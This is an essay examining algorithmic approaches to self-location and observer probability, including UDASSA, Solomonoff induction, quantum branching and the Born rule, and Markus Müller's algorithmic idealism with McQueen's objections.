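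He illustrates the problem with a bet. God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other occasion. The theory gives you a 75 per cent chance of being in room 1. Each time you wake, someone offers you a bet in which you receive $30 if you are in room 1 and pay $70 if you are in room 2. By the theory's odds you gain $5 on average, so you accept on both occasions and lose $40 overall every time God repeats the experiment.

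Carlsmith admits that the shortest program would hardly ever work by room numbers, but he objects more deeply that nobody knows how it would work. In Sleeping Beauty, a standard puzzle about self-location, the answer depends on how the program works. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory in between. If the three possible awakenings have equally long addresses, her probability for heads is 1/3. But a program might use one bit for the coin and, only after tails, a second bit for the day. Each tails awakening then has half the weight of the heads awakening, and her probability for heads is 1/2. The wiki page gives both calculations but no way to choose between them.

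This criticism seems to me more damaging than the one about room numbers. We can be fairly sure that a crystal gets less weight than a brain, because their program lengths differ by billions of bits. Puzzles about copies and awakenings depend on differences of one or two bits, and we can't estimate program lengths nearly that accurately, even on an agreed machine. Anyone who says that UDASSA gives the right answer to such a puzzle has probably chosen the observer program with the answer in mind.

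Carlsmith also asks why he isn't a quark. A program that picks out a quark should be much shorter than one that picks out a person's sense data, because the laws of physics already mention quarks. Finney's summary raises the same difficulty, saying that you might apparently be a table, or the number 3. Finney responds by considering only objects whose nature and complexity are similar to ours. Garrett (2011), in *The Observer Class Hypothesis*, instead says that a crucial step towards defining a typical observer is to explain why one should exist as an observer at all. The worry is serious if we imagine a random draw from everything that exists, but it matters less if we use the weights to compare explanations of an experience we already know we are having, because no program that outputs a quark produces that experience.

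### When one camera becomes two

Suppose that at noon a machine makes a perfect copy of a camera and its file. One camera then goes to a red room and the other to a blue one. Before noon, some of the programs that fit the file will go on to output images of the red room, and others images of the blue room. If one bit is enough to specify the room, the two groups of programs have equal weight, and Solomonoff induction gives each colour a probability of one half.

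It does not expect to see both rooms, because a program that printed data from both cameras would have to follow two objects and merge their signals, which would take extra bits. After noon, each file shows a single room, and the programs that predicted the other room are ruled out. If the blue room has a giant arrow above it, the blue camera may be easier to specify, and the odds may shift towards blue.

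The case is harder if someone destroys the camera and rebuilds it from new parts. Some programs follow the original material, so their data stop, while others follow whatever does the camera's job, so their data continue. As in the anvil story, nothing observed beforehand favours either kind, so the prediction depends on which rule is shorter.

These predictions are possible because the file ties each observation to the ones before it. UDASSA instead weighs each moment separately, which Dai came to see as a serious limitation. In his example, you are copied at time 0, and then the copy is copied at time 1. At time 2 there are three people. Should you have expected to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3? If the three moments have equally long addresses, each has a third of the weight. But a program that follows you through the branching needs one bit at the first split, and a second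 bit only if it followed the copy. The original therefore gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/4.

UDASSA supplies the three equal weights without implying that they are chances of becoming anyone. In 1998 Dai deliberately separated the weights on moments from the probability that "I will observe X". Getting the probability from the weights requires a separate theory of identity, and he thought that no such theory could be tested, because all the evidence anyone has is their current experience and memories. He went further in 1999, in reply to Finney, who had tried to imagine himself as a random moment and pictured his consciousness in 1999 for an instant and then in a slave in ancient Rome. Dai said that consciousness doesn't jump around and that its forward flow is an illusion.

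This position is consistent, but it gives up most of what we wanted from a predictor. One could restore prediction by taking all the moments that include a memory of this one and calculating what share of their weight belongs to moments of seeing red. That would be a new assumption, and with repeated copying it gives 1/3, whereas the program that follows a person gives 1/2. Müller avoids the choice by treating the chance of the next state as basic, and the subtitle of *Algorithmic Idealism* is the question of what you should believe you will experience next.

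### Ninety extra copies

Dai explained why he abandoned the theory in two messages from 2007, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer you can't escape. He throws a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 more copies of you. He then asks whether the die landed on 0. The copies all think exactly alike, so they must give the same answer. If it is correct, he will support your family.

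Of the ten equally likely outcomes, the one where the die shows 0 contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain nine copies in total. If each copy has the same weight, the probability that the die shows 0 is 91/100. Yet Dai would answer "no", because that helps his family in nine cases out of ten and the number of copies makes no difference to them.

A commenter replies that the probability could still be 0.91, because the scientist pays once for each throw, not once for each copy, so the best answer isn't always the most probable one. Another commenter questions the 0.91 because specifying one of the copies takes about 6.5 bits (log₂ 90). Each copy might therefore have only a small share of the original weight, and the total for 0 would stay at 0.1. This is the same disagreement as before, about whether each copy adds weight because it has its own coordinates or the copies split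 the original weight because the program follows you through the copying.

Either reply saves the theory from contradiction, but neither answers Dai's main point that someone deciding what to do needs to know how much the outcomes matter, which may have little to do with the weight of his own moment. Dai also saw no reason to prefer one universal machine to another, and he didn't want to rule out worlds that no computer could simulate. He concluded that the weights could be subjective, expressing how much one cares about different outcomes.

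Carlsmith considers this reading too. It removes the mystery about souls, since people can care about whatever they like. But caring 27 times as much about someone in room 1 as about someone in room 10 would be a strange prejudice, and the suffering of both would be equally real.

### The price of a quantum branch

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system usually assigns a number called an amplitude to each of several possible outcomes, and we observe only one outcome. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Finney thought this was the one big problem with UDASSA. The universe splits at least every nanosecond or so, and the number of branches grows exponentially. He guessed that a given moment would occupy something like 1 part in 2^(2¹⁰⁰) of the whole. The observer program would need about 2¹⁰⁰ bits to specify the branch, far more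 than the experience contains.

Finney returned to the worry a few weeks later, in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005). One way out was that most branches might contain the same people, which seemed absurd to him. Another was that the many-worlds interpretation might be false and quantum states collapse to a single outcome. But a program for such a universe needs a source of randomness, and including a table with a bit for every event would make it enormous. He therefore concluded that quantum events, and so every accident in history, would have to come from a short pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined by a small starting number.

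We don't have to accept any of this, because describing an observer's random outcomes takes the same number of bits whether there is one world or many, as it did with Schmidhuber's machine. If a physicist records 100 measurements, each with two equally likely results, specifying the physicist's branch out of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. A theory with collapse gives the same record a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so describing it also takes 100 bits.

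The observer program also doesn't have to specify the outcome of every split in the universe. If a particle decay in a distant galaxy causes a split without affecting you, both branches contain your present moment, each with half the weight. The halves add up to the original weight, just as the weights of different arrangements of unobserved particles did.

Only the events that make a difference to the moment add to the program's length. If *P* is the total probability of all the branches that contain the moment at a given place, these events add −log₂ *P* bits, and a collapse theory with the same probabilities has the same *P*. Finney noted that we needn't narrow the search to one exact branch, but his estimate still depends on the number of branches.

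*P* could be very small, since it has to cover all the accidents that led to a particular brain existing on this planet. Nobody has worked out whether *P* is larger than the weight of a program that prints the experience directly. But this is a question about how improbable we are according to physics, and it gives us no reason to prefer collapse to many worlds.

The argument for a pseudo-random generator fails for a related reason. A generator with a *k*-bit starting number can produce up to 2ᵏ different histories, each with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ times some constant, so their total weight is that constant. A program that reads truly random bits from the input tape spreads a similar total over many more histories, so each one weighs very little. The universal prior therefore allows quantum randomness to be fake but doesn't require it, and would come to favour that possibility if someone found the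 generator's pattern in the data.

### Squared amplitudes

So far we have taken the probabilities of quantum outcomes for granted. Physicists calculate them with the Born rule, under which the probability of an outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude. If two outcomes have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. Critics of the many-worlds interpretation ask where these probabilities come from if both outcomes happen.

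Christiano answers that an observer program for a quantum universe has to include some rule for picking out a branch. He compares rule A, which selects branches in proportion to the squares of their amplitudes, with rule B, which uses the amplitudes themselves. Either rule can be part of a program, but a universe seen through rule B would look nothing like ours. A third rule might use B for everything up to the next experiment and A from then on. It would fit the past badly, and it would need extra bits to specify the change, as would a theory on which the laws of physics change tomorrow.

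Repeated measurements can distinguish rule A from rule B. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the first outcome has a probability of 0.6/1.4, or about 43 per cent, under rule B, compared with 36 per cent under rule A. If nature follows the Born rule, encoding each outcome takes on average about 0.014 bits more under rule B than under rule A. After 10,000 measurements the difference is about 140 bits, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by roughly 10⁴².

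This shows that someone who has watched quantum experiments should expect the Born rule to continue, but it doesn't explain why the rule held in the first place. To explain that, Christiano suggests that A is also the simpler rule. The squares of the amplitudes always add up to the same total as a quantum state changes, so a program only has to scale them once, but the total of the unsquared amplitudes can change. Suppose the branch with amplitude 0.6 splits into four branches with amplitudes of 0.3. The four squares still add up to 0.36, but the four amplitudes add up to 1.2, so under rule B the later split raises the probability of the first outcome from 43 to 60 per cent. The program would have to rescale its probabilities at every step, and in an infinite universe the total might be infinite.

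The mathematics is correct, and it does make rule B look like an unnatural choice. But the argument is fairly weak as an explanation, because an instruction to rescale the probabilities is short, perhaps a few dozen bits, and we could choose a universal machine that needs no extra bits for it. The comparison also covers only the rules that Christiano thought of. Christiano himself says that our being described by A instead of B is no more or less mysterious than the laws of physics being what they are. Carlsmith was unsure whether the argument was meant to show that UDASSA is compatible with the Born rule, predicts it, or explains it. I think it shows that the two are compatible, and gives a slight reason to believe that UDASSA predicts the rule.

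In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to derive the rule from decision theory, by asking how someone should choose between actions when every outcome will happen in some branch. Price (2008) describes the view that this has settled the matter as optimistic. Randall (2014), in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, says that the attempts to derive the rule from the position of an observer inside the quantum state "are not really analytic proofs". On Christiano's account, no such proof is needed, because the rule for selecting an observer is one of the laws of physics, and we learn it from experience as we learn the others.

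## Deriving an external world from first-person states

UDASSA gives every moment of experience a weight, but the weights don't determine what an observer should expect to experience next. In *Law without law*, the physicist Müller (2019) starts from the chance of each possible next experience and tries to derive everything else from it, including the external world. Müller circulated the first version in 2017 and now calls the approach algorithmic idealism. A less technical account, *Algorithmic Idealism*, appeared in *Foundations of Physics* in 2026.

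### A question physics leaves open

Müller introduces his motive with a story. A dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain, which will destroy it, and to simulate them a few days later. The patient asks the doctor whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is nothing to ask, because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a program later.

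An experiment would not answer the patient's question. However many people the company scans, every simulated person will remember the hospital and say that they woke up, even if the original died and a copy with the same memories took their place. We could invent a theory on which the patient wakes up only if the hospital room is colder than 30°C. The temperature is an ordinary physical fact, but no test that physicists could carry out together would show whether the patient's waking up depends on it.

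Physical theories don't always predict what observers will experience. Müller and his co-author C. L. Jones call this gap Restriction A. Normally we predict what we will see by working out what will happen in the world and locating ourselves in it. But when someone makes copies of us, a complete description of the world contains several people who continue our lives, and nothing in it identifies one of them as the person we will be.

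Giving every copy the same probability is an extra assumption, not a result of physics. It also fails in one of Müller's examples, which has infinitely many copies, each slightly less like you than the one before. As Dai pointed out, equal probabilities are impossible in such a case, and there is no obvious copy at which to stop counting. Srednicki and Hartle filled the same gap in cosmology with a separate hypothesis about which copy is ours, but Müller wants a single law for all such cases.

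Restriction A can also apply to several observers at once. *Algorithmic Idealism* describes a quantum thought experiment by Bong and colleagues in which Charlie and Debbie sit in sealed laboratories and each measure one of two entangled particles. Alice, who is outside, either asks Charlie for his result or performs a quantum measurement on his whole laboratory, including him. Bob does the same with Debbie. If quantum theory holds for whole laboratories, the results can rule out any single probability distribution over what all four people observe, unless we give up locality or the independence of the experimenters' choices.

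Müller accepts the restriction for several observers and takes it as a hint that they don't always share a world. He concedes that others may prefer to give up locality. For a single observer, he regards the restriction as a fault that a better theory should remove.

A physicalist could say that the patient's question has no definite answer, like the question of whether viruses are alive. Müller finds this absurd, because the patient will experience something, and he thinks it must be possible to say something about what that will be. But the physicalist can agree that every copy will experience something and deny that there is any further fact about which of those experiences will be the patient's. Müller's theory assumes that each experience has at least a probability of being the patient's.

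### Two postulates

Algorithmic idealism has two postulates:

1. There is an infinite list of self states, which are the patterns that one can be at a given subjective moment. Your self state determines everything there is to say about you at that moment, including your past and future.
2. Your present self state *x* always gives way to a different one. Which one comes next is random for you, and the chance of each candidate *y* is what a universal method of induction would predict from *x*.

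Your self state includes your present experiences and all your memories, conscious or not. It doesn't include the craters on the far side of the Moon, unless you have seen a photograph of them. You are still in some self state under anaesthesia, and most self states don't describe anything we would call an observer.

Müller treats a person as a pattern, as many philosophers would, but without their further claim that the pattern exists in a particular brain at a particular place. McQueen and Müller's slogan is "You are an unembedded pattern." On this view, if two brains contain your pattern, it is a mistake to think that you are really one of them and don't know which. They compare this to asking whether the number five is really the number of fingers on your left hand or on your right.

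In the ordinary view, your brain connects each of your states to the next. Here there is no brain to do this, so the second postulate is a law that acts on the states directly. "Next" means only what comes next for you, not what comes later on a clock, since there are no clocks at this level.

Müller chose universal induction for this law because it agrees with physics wherever physics makes predictions. If a computable process generates an observer's data, Solomonoff's predictions approach the probabilities of that process. Unlike physics, the method also gives an answer when someone copies the observer. Müller also argues that it needs no arbitrary ingredients. He imagines a mathematician drawing strings from an urn by describing them, which makes strings with short descriptions easier to draw.

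Solomonoff's theorem applies to data from a computable source, but Müller drops the assumption of a source and treats the forecast itself as the law. We wouldn't normally conclude from a forecaster's success that forecasts produce the weather. The case for the theory therefore depends on whether an external world can be derived from this law without being assumed.

### The bit model

To prove anything, Müller needs an exact version of the postulates, and he calls his first attempt the bit model. Every finite string of zeros and ones is a self state, and a state *x* always becomes either *x*0 or *x*1:

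chance that *x* becomes *xb* = *P*(*xb*) / *P*(*x*).

Here *P* is the universal prior with Solomonoff's rescaling, so the chances of a 0 and a 1 always add up to 1. An observer in state 1011 will next be in state 10110 or 10111. The chance of a longer continuation is the product of the chances of its bits. Rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death, so no observer's string ever ends in this model.

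Solomonoff induction uses this formula to predict the next bit in a camera's file. In the bit model, though, the string represents the entire observer, not just the data the observer has received.

Nobody knows which string represents a given person, so the model would be of little use if the choice of code mattered. Suppose one code represents your state as 0011111 and another swaps the zeros and ones, representing it as 1100000. For any universal machine *U*, we can build a second machine that runs *U* and flips every bit of its output. The second machine is also universal, and it gives 1100000 the same probability that *U* gives 0011111. Changing the code therefore has the same effect as changing the machine, and the set of all universal priors stays the same.

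Müller proves this for every change of code that a computer can carry out and reverse, as long as the change preserves the way states grow one bit at a time. He compares the bits to coordinates in general relativity, which physicists can choose almost freely without changing any prediction. The theory depends on how easily a computer can get from one state to another, and a single 0 or 1 means nothing by itself.

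### Chances without fixed values

A reasoner can use Solomonoff's probabilities to work out what to expect. Müller uses them as objective chances, like the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour. In his example, an insect crawling across the edge of a table has a high chance of soon being in a state of falling, even if it is too simple to have beliefs. Its nervous system may contain information that indicates the edge, and this information affects the chance even if the insect is unaware of it.

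The same law applies to things that aren't observers. Suppose we divide the layer within a kilometre of sea level into cubes a nanometre wide and record roughly what each contains. The resulting string would describe fossils, libraries and photographs of distant stars. A team of scientists with unlimited computing power could probably work out the laws of physics from it and predict how the string will change. *Algorithmic Idealism* uses this example to explain how an unlabelled string could determine the right probabilities. The agreement with physics depends on the assumption that an algorithm can compute the probabilities of all physical experiments.

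Treating the probabilities as chances removes the old objection that nobody can compute the universal prior. That is a drawback in a method of prediction, but an atom doesn't have to calculate its chance of decaying. However, the choice of universal machine becomes a more serious problem. Two people can reasonably start with different priors, but we would expect an objective chance to have one value.

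Müller's bit model doesn't give a definite probability for any single step, because for any given state, some universal machine makes the chance of a 1 almost any number we like. Its predictions are the claims that hold whichever machine we choose, as long as we keep using the same one. Müller defends this in an imaginary conversation between three physicists. The first wants to know what a photon will do at a half-silvered mirror. The second can offer only a probability of 50 per cent and says that nature contains nothing more definite. The third can offer only a collection of probability distributions and says that nature doesn't single out one of them.

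The comparison shows that the idea is coherent, but the loss is greatest in the cases that motivated the theory, such as that of the patient in the story, who faces one transition rather than an endless series. Müller can offer only a rule of thumb that a future is more likely if it is easier to compress given your present state. A simple simulated world is therefore a more likely future for the patient than an elaborate paradise designed for them. His advice in *Algorithmic Idealism* is to "be hopeful".

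### The emergence theorem

Let *W* be a world that a computer could simulate, possibly using random bits. Suppose *W* contains a string that grows over time, such as a record of everything that has happened in someone's brain, and that a computable rule finds this string at each moment. The rule corresponds to Hutter's observer program. Together, *W* and the rule determine a probability distribution for the string, μ_W.

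Now take an observer who isn't in *W* or any other world, and whose string grows only according to *P*. Müller's main theorem is that, for every such *W*,

with probability at least 2^(−*K*(μ_W)), *P*(*b* | *x*) − μ_W(*b* | *x*) tends to 0 as *x* grows,

where *P*(*b* | *x*) is the chance that the next bit is *b*. In other words, the observer may come to have the same chances as someone who lives in *W*, and the guaranteed probability of this is higher for simpler worlds. Solomonoff assumed that μ generates the string and showed that the universal predictor approaches μ. Müller assumes that the universal prior generates the string and shows that it may approach μ anyway, so he calls the result "inverse Solomonoff induction".

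The proof has two steps. First, collect all the infinite strings along which the chances given by *P* approach those given by μ_W, and call this set *S*. By Solomonoff's theorem, a string that μ_W generates is almost certain to be in *S*, so μ_W(*S*) = 1. Second, use dominance. *P* gives every finite string at least 2^(−*K*(μ_W)) times the probability that μ_W gives it, and the same is true of sets of infinite strings. Therefore

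*P*(*S*) ≥ 2^(−*K*(μ_W)) × μ_W(*S*) = 2^(−*K*(μ_W)).

We can picture this as a universal machine with random input. With probability 2^(−*K*(μ_W)), the input begins with a shortest program for μ_W, and from then on the machine's output follows the laws of *W*.

The theorem is correct, but the guarantee is very weak for a world like ours. If we use Hutter's estimate of 160,000 bits for the laws of physics and ignore the rule for finding the observer, the guaranteed probability is about 10^(−48,000). A fair coin with a 5-bit program is guaranteed a probability of at least 1/32. An observer whose bits are all coin tosses obeys a very simple law, but we would not call anything in that observer's experience a world.

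The online edition of *Algorithmic Idealism* considers a related objection, that our observations are far too complex to come from a law that favours simplicity. Müller replies that a simple process, such as tossing a coin repeatedly, can have complex results. This is right, but it doesn't explain why our laws aren't simpler. The theory does better with an observer whose self state already contains a lifetime of orderly memories, because the order will then probably continue, but this takes the orderly memories for granted.

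Müller also doesn't know whether every observer's chances will eventually approach those of some computable world. The theorem gives a minimum probability for each world, but these minimums don't add up to 1, so it doesn't rule out observers whose chances never approach those of any computable world.

He has a weaker result that covers more cases. It applies to any yes-or-no property of a self state that a program can check, such as whether at least 90 per cent of the bits are 1s, provided the property can always hold for another step if it has held so far. If it has held at every step, the chance that it fails at the next one tends to 0, and the chances of failure at all later steps add up to a finite total.

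This result is of limited use for prediction, because properties that have always held together can conflict later. Suppose an observer has received only 1s. "The last bit is 1" and "the last bit is 1 up to step *N*, and 0 after that", where *N* is far in the future, have both always been true, so the result applies to both. Müller answers that the simpler regularity becomes stable sooner, so the observer should expect another 1. He compares the case to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why we expect emeralds to stay green rather than turn blue on a certain date.

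### Living as if in a world

Once an observer's chances are close to those of μ_W, a program for μ_W is a very good guide to what will happen. The program may keep track of planets, people and bricks in its working memory and print only the observer's string. Alice, as Müller calls the observer, can't compute *P*, but she may be able to work out how this program operates and use it to predict her future. She will naturally call it her external world. If a brick in the program is about to hit her head, she has good reason to move, because her next state is very likely to be pain.

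No machine has to run the program. Müller calls such computations convenient and meaningful fictions, which exist only as mathematical objects do. *W* contains a representation of Alice, but she isn't located there. Hutter assumes an objective world, whereas Müller derives one as an approximate description of how Alice's states change.

The theorem doesn't determine everything about that world, because it concerns only μ_W. Two programs can give Alice the same chances even if one deletes every photon that leaves her reach and the other doesn't. Müller accepts that she can describe her world in many ways, just as some physicists add unobservable "pilot waves" to quantum mechanics and others leave them out. He conjectures that the number of equally short programs is limited. The boundary between world and observer is also as unclear as it was for Hutter, since *K*(μ_W) is the length of a program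 that covers both.

Müller argues that Alice should expect her world to have a beginning. A computation with a short program starts in a simple state and usually becomes more complicated as it runs. If Alice uses the laws she has discovered to work backwards, she will find simpler and simpler states, and she might call the earliest the Big Bang. The argument is suggestive, but it isn't part of the theorem. The start of a computation need not be the start of time, because a program could start with a simple state in the middle of a world's history and compute the past and future from there.

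Most people would object that the brain determines what someone experiences next. Müller agrees that it does throughout ordinary life, and says in the online edition of *Algorithmic Idealism* that a fact can have two correct explanations. His example is the Great Wall of China, which exists both because people wanted protection from nomads and because of the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. In the same way, he says, both your brain and the universal prior explain your self state.

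The analogy is imperfect because the brain and the universal prior can imply different chances for what you experience next. The two explanations of the wall can't conflict, since its builders were made of atoms that obeyed the laws of physics, and so both describe the same events. On Müller's view, the brain explains your experience only while your chances match those of the world that contains it. If they ever differ, the universal prior determines what you experience.

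### Observers who never forget

Each state in the bit model contains all the earlier ones. An observer in state 1011 must previously have been in states 101, 10 and 1, so observers in the model never lose information, although people do. Müller lists the postulates he would prefer, which let a state lead to one with less information, and calls the ones he uses "deficient". He uses them because the existing theorems about the universal prior concern strings that only grow. He expects these postulates to work approximately for an observer who remembers a great deal.

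The flaw affects the main theorem, which describes the limit of an endlessly growing string. An observer with a finite memory never reaches that limit. Müller expects that a better model would keep an observer's chances close to those of *W* for as long as the self state contains enough evidence of *W*. After a drastic loss of memory, the observer would "fall out of the world" and might later settle into another one. If this happened often enough, he suggests, every observer would eventually have a period in a computable world, which would help with the cases that the theorem doesn't cover. None of this is proved. The online edition of *Algorithmic Idealism* calls the missing model the "erasure problem" and describes it as work in progress.

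### McQueen's dilemma

In July 2026, McQueen and Müller published an adversarial collaboration, a joint paper in which a critic and a defender of a theory try to find the source of their disagreement. McQueen, a philosopher and a realist about the external world, asks what the chances in Müller's theory are chances of. The first postulate makes you a pattern, which doesn't move, but the second concerns what happens to "you", which seems to require something that moves from one state to another. McQueen considers two explanations of what "you" refers to, both taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and argues that neither works.

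According to what Parfit calls the Ego Theory, a self is something beyond its states, much like a soul. Self states would then be empty shells that selves jump between at random. McQueen imagines you talking to a close relative when, by very bad luck, their self jumps into a state that has nothing to do with your conversation. You notice nothing unusual, but it is unclear who or what you are now talking to.

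Split brains raise the same problem. Suppose surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain and put each half in a new body, and both survive. If the two resulting states continue the original equally well, the chance of each is about one half. A soul could go to only one of them, so the other body would contain nobody, and no test could show which. Every self could even jump into the same state at once, leaving all the others empty.

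Parfit preferred the Bundle Theory, on which a self is just a series of states with the right connections between them. If a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy on a space station, a bundle theorist can describe everything that happened and say that there is no further fact about whether you survived. The same answer works for split brains, and for cases where the machine copies only some of your cells and it would be hard to say exactly how many you need to survive.

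McQueen argues that Müller can't use this theory, because states are normally connected by a continuous path through space and time, and unembedded patterns have no place or time. Psychological connections don't help, since the set of self states contains every possible continuation, including ones where you read the next sentence, reread this one or throw the page away. If a self always followed the most probable continuation, nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone, and in the split-brain case no continuation is the most probable.

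His point about psychological connections is slightly too strong for the bit model, where every later state begins with your present one. This property specifies exactly which states can count as your future, without mentioning space or time. But every such state qualifies, so the property doesn't explain what it would mean for you to become one and not another. It also depends on observers never forgetting, an assumption Müller hopes to remove.

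### Alice and her copies

Müller rejects both of Parfit's theories and says algorithmic idealism doesn't need a self. It treats the question "What will happen to me next?" as basic and doesn't define "me" in other terms. He points out that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

Müller illustrates his answer with repeated copying. Someone copies Alice, the two copies observe different things, each is copied again, and so on for *n* rounds. At the end, 2ⁿ people remember being Alice. Müller holds that whether a self state is conscious depends only on the state itself, so all of them are conscious if they seem to be. Before the copying starts, Alice has a chance *P*(*y* | *x*) of ending up in each final state *y*. But no fact about the world, then or later, determines which of these outcomes "actually happened".

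This answers the charge that the theory secretly relies on souls, since it treats every copy alike. It is less clear whether it explains the chances. Suppose Alice is copied, and everyone is copied again in each later round, for ten rounds in all. In each pair, one copy sees a red room and the other a blue room, and the chance of seeing red is always 90 per cent. Of the 1,024 people at the end, 638 have seen red five times or fewer. Alice's chance of becoming one of these 638 is about 0.16 per cent, yet they are the majority, and each has strong evidence that the 90 per cent figure was wrong.

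Müller accepts that some copies will wrongly reject the theory, but says you are very unlikely to end up as one of them. He compares them to a lottery winner who refuses to believe that winning is unlikely, and argues that no theory of probability can protect everyone from misleading evidence. But when you buy a lottery ticket, you will probably lose, and then nobody wins with your ticket, whereas all 638 copies are certain to exist. To say Alice probably won't "end up" as one of them, we need to know what ending up as someone means, which is what McQueen asked.

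The comparison with quantum theory has a similar limit. Physicists can repeat an experiment thousands of times and check the predicted probabilities against a shared record of the results, but Alice has only her own memories, and every possible set of memories belongs to one of the copies. Her memories are evidence about the chances only if it already makes sense to say that she was more likely to become one copy than another. Many-worlds theorists face much the same difficulty, but they can at least point to amplitudes in the physical description of the branches.

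McQueen and Müller agree that the meaning of the chances needs more work and that Müller can't appeal to repeated experiments as a quantum physicist can, but they don't think the objection forces him to change the postulates. That seems fair, since the theorems hold whatever the chances mean. But a chance is usually the chance of something that might not happen, and all of Alice's possible future states exist as patterns in any case. Müller can take it as a basic fact that she is more likely to become some of them than others. The doctor in his story could still reply that, once we have described every copy, there is no further fact about which one she is more likely to become.

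## When observers share a world and when they do not

Müller's main theorem concerns a single observer, Alice, whose chances may come to match those of a simple world. That world will usually contain other people. But nobody in his theory is located in a world, so when Alice watches her friend Bob eat breakfast, it doesn't follow that Bob will have the experiences she sees him having. Müller therefore has to prove that the two share a world, which a realist can simply assume.

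### Two chances for one sunrise

Suppose Alice knows enough to be almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow and that Bob will be awake to watch. The third-person chance that she will see Bob see the sunrise is then close to 100 per cent. Alice's world contains Bob's brain, a computable rule finds the string of bits it encodes, and the laws of her world give a probability to each way the string might grow.

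Bob's string is also a self state. What happens next to anyone in that state depends only on the universal prior, which therefore determines Bob's first-person chance of seeing the sun rise. On the ordinary view, the two chances can't differ because they are chances of the same event. In Müller's theory, they come from separate calculations, and he takes objective reality to mean that they agree.

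Müller proves that they agree in the long run. If *x* is Bob's string, *P*₁ gives his first-person chances and *P*₃ his third-person chances, then

*P*₁(*b* | *x*) − *P*₃(*b* | *x*) tends to 0 as *x* grows, with probability 1 according to *P*₃.

The proof applies Solomonoff's theorem to *P*₃, which is computable because Alice's world and the rule for finding Bob are both computable. By the theorem, the universal prior's predictions approach those of any computable distribution on the strings that distribution generates. The guarantee for Alice herself was tiny, but this one is certain because it takes her world as given and concerns only a string inside it.

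Statisticians have a similar result, in which two people who start with different beliefs come to agree after seeing the same data. That result assumes the two people already share a world, and only their opinions converge. Here chances converge, and the theorem is meant to establish that the world is shared.

The theorem assumes that Bob's string grows forever and never loses a bit, which means that Bob never dies, forgets anything or freezes permanently in one state.

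### How complex a friend has to be

A result about endless strings doesn't tell Alice much about Bob this morning. For finite strings, McQueen and Müller give a condition under which the two chances should already be close:

*K*(Bob's state) must be much larger than *K*(*P*₃).

Here *K*(*P*₃) is the length of the shortest program for how Bob's state evolves in Alice's world, including the rule for finding him.

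Suppose Bob is very simple. *K*(*P*₃) is 1,000 bits, while a 70-bit program prints his present state and then an endless row of 0s. Both programs fit his state, but the second has 2⁹³⁰ times the weight of the first, so Bob's next bit will almost certainly be a 0, whatever Alice's physics implies. If Bob instead has a lifetime of memories, the shortest description of his state probably uses the laws of Alice's world. A program that departed from those laws would then have to contain both the laws and an instruction to abandon them.

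Real people seem to meet the condition easily. Finney estimated the connections in the cortex at 10¹³ bits, and Hutter estimated the laws of physics at 160,000 bits. Even if the rule for reading Bob's brain makes *K*(*P*₃) as large as a billion bits, the limit on Solomonoff's errors implies that we should expect the two chances to differ by 0.1 or more at about 35 billion bits of Bob's string at most. By Finney's estimate of sensory input, a person receives that many bits in just over a minute. The theorem doesn't determine where in the string those bits fall, so they need not all come in early childhood.

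Müller offers the condition as a reasonable conjecture and doesn't prove it. Complexity can't be enough by itself, because a string of coin tosses is extremely complex and contains no trace of Alice's world. His explanation also requires that Bob's state be typical of what her world produces and that no rival program account for it better.

### Probabilistic zombies

When the two chances differ, Müller calls Bob a "probabilistic zombie". The name is misleading because philosophers use "zombie" for a being that behaves like a person but has no experience, whereas Alice's Bob may be fully conscious. After the sunrise, his brain encodes a self state in which he has seen it, and that state is as real as any other. But someone in Bob's state the night before had little chance of reaching it. In *Algorithmic Idealism* Müller changes the term to "probabilistic changeling", after the creature that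 demons in medieval folklore left in place of a stolen child.

His example is Charlie, who lives in a simple simulated world on your computer. She is complex enough for universal induction to infer the laws of that world from her state, so her first-person and third-person chances agree. You then edit the program to place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, and the simulation shows Charlie walking outside and staring at it. Her first-person chances depend only on her state before the edit, which you didn't touch, so she will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit, while the person you see on the screen is someone else.

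Müller presents this as a malicious act, but the same reasoning applies to a kind one. If you stopped a simulated flood just before it reached Charlie, you would see her survive, but her first-person chance of drowning would not change. This is very hard to believe, and it shows that without the convergence theorem we would have no reason to think that helping a friend helps anyone who was our friend a moment ago.

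### The meteorite

Müller next drops the assumption that Bob survives. In Alice's world, a meteorite has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Bob. If it hits, his string has no continuation, so the third-person probabilities of his possible next states add up to 0.01. Martin and colleagues would interpret the missing 0.99 as the probability of death. But under Müller's second postulate, every self state is followed by another, so the first-person probability that Bob will experience something next is 1. Müller calls this subjective immortality.

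Bob's experience depends on which programs still have weight. Alice's world now contributes only a hundredth of its former weight to his future. If all the rival programs that fit his state together have a ten-thousandth of that former weight, he has a 99 per cent chance of seeing the meteorite miss. If his chance of survival in Alice's world were instead one in 10³⁰, the rivals would dominate and her world would no longer be a guide to what happens to him, although she attends his funeral in both cases.

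Müller doubts that Bob would keep his memories, since the bit model leaves out forgetting. He suspects that the impact would erase most of them and that Bob would start again from a much simpler state. He therefore doubts that his theory supports "quantum suicide", the idea that people could ensure they experience only good outcomes by arranging to die in all the others.

Subjective immortality follows directly from the postulate that every state has a successor, so it is not evidence about death. Someone who thinks that experience stops at death will reject the postulate, and none of the theorems gives them a reason to accept it.

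### Simulated people

The dying patient in Müller's story wanted to know whether they would wake up in a simulation. Müller's answer depends on whether the simulation is closed or open. A closed simulation runs from its initial program, perhaps with some random bits, and receives nothing else from outside. An open one also receives information from the outside world, for example when programmers intervene or talk to the inhabitants.

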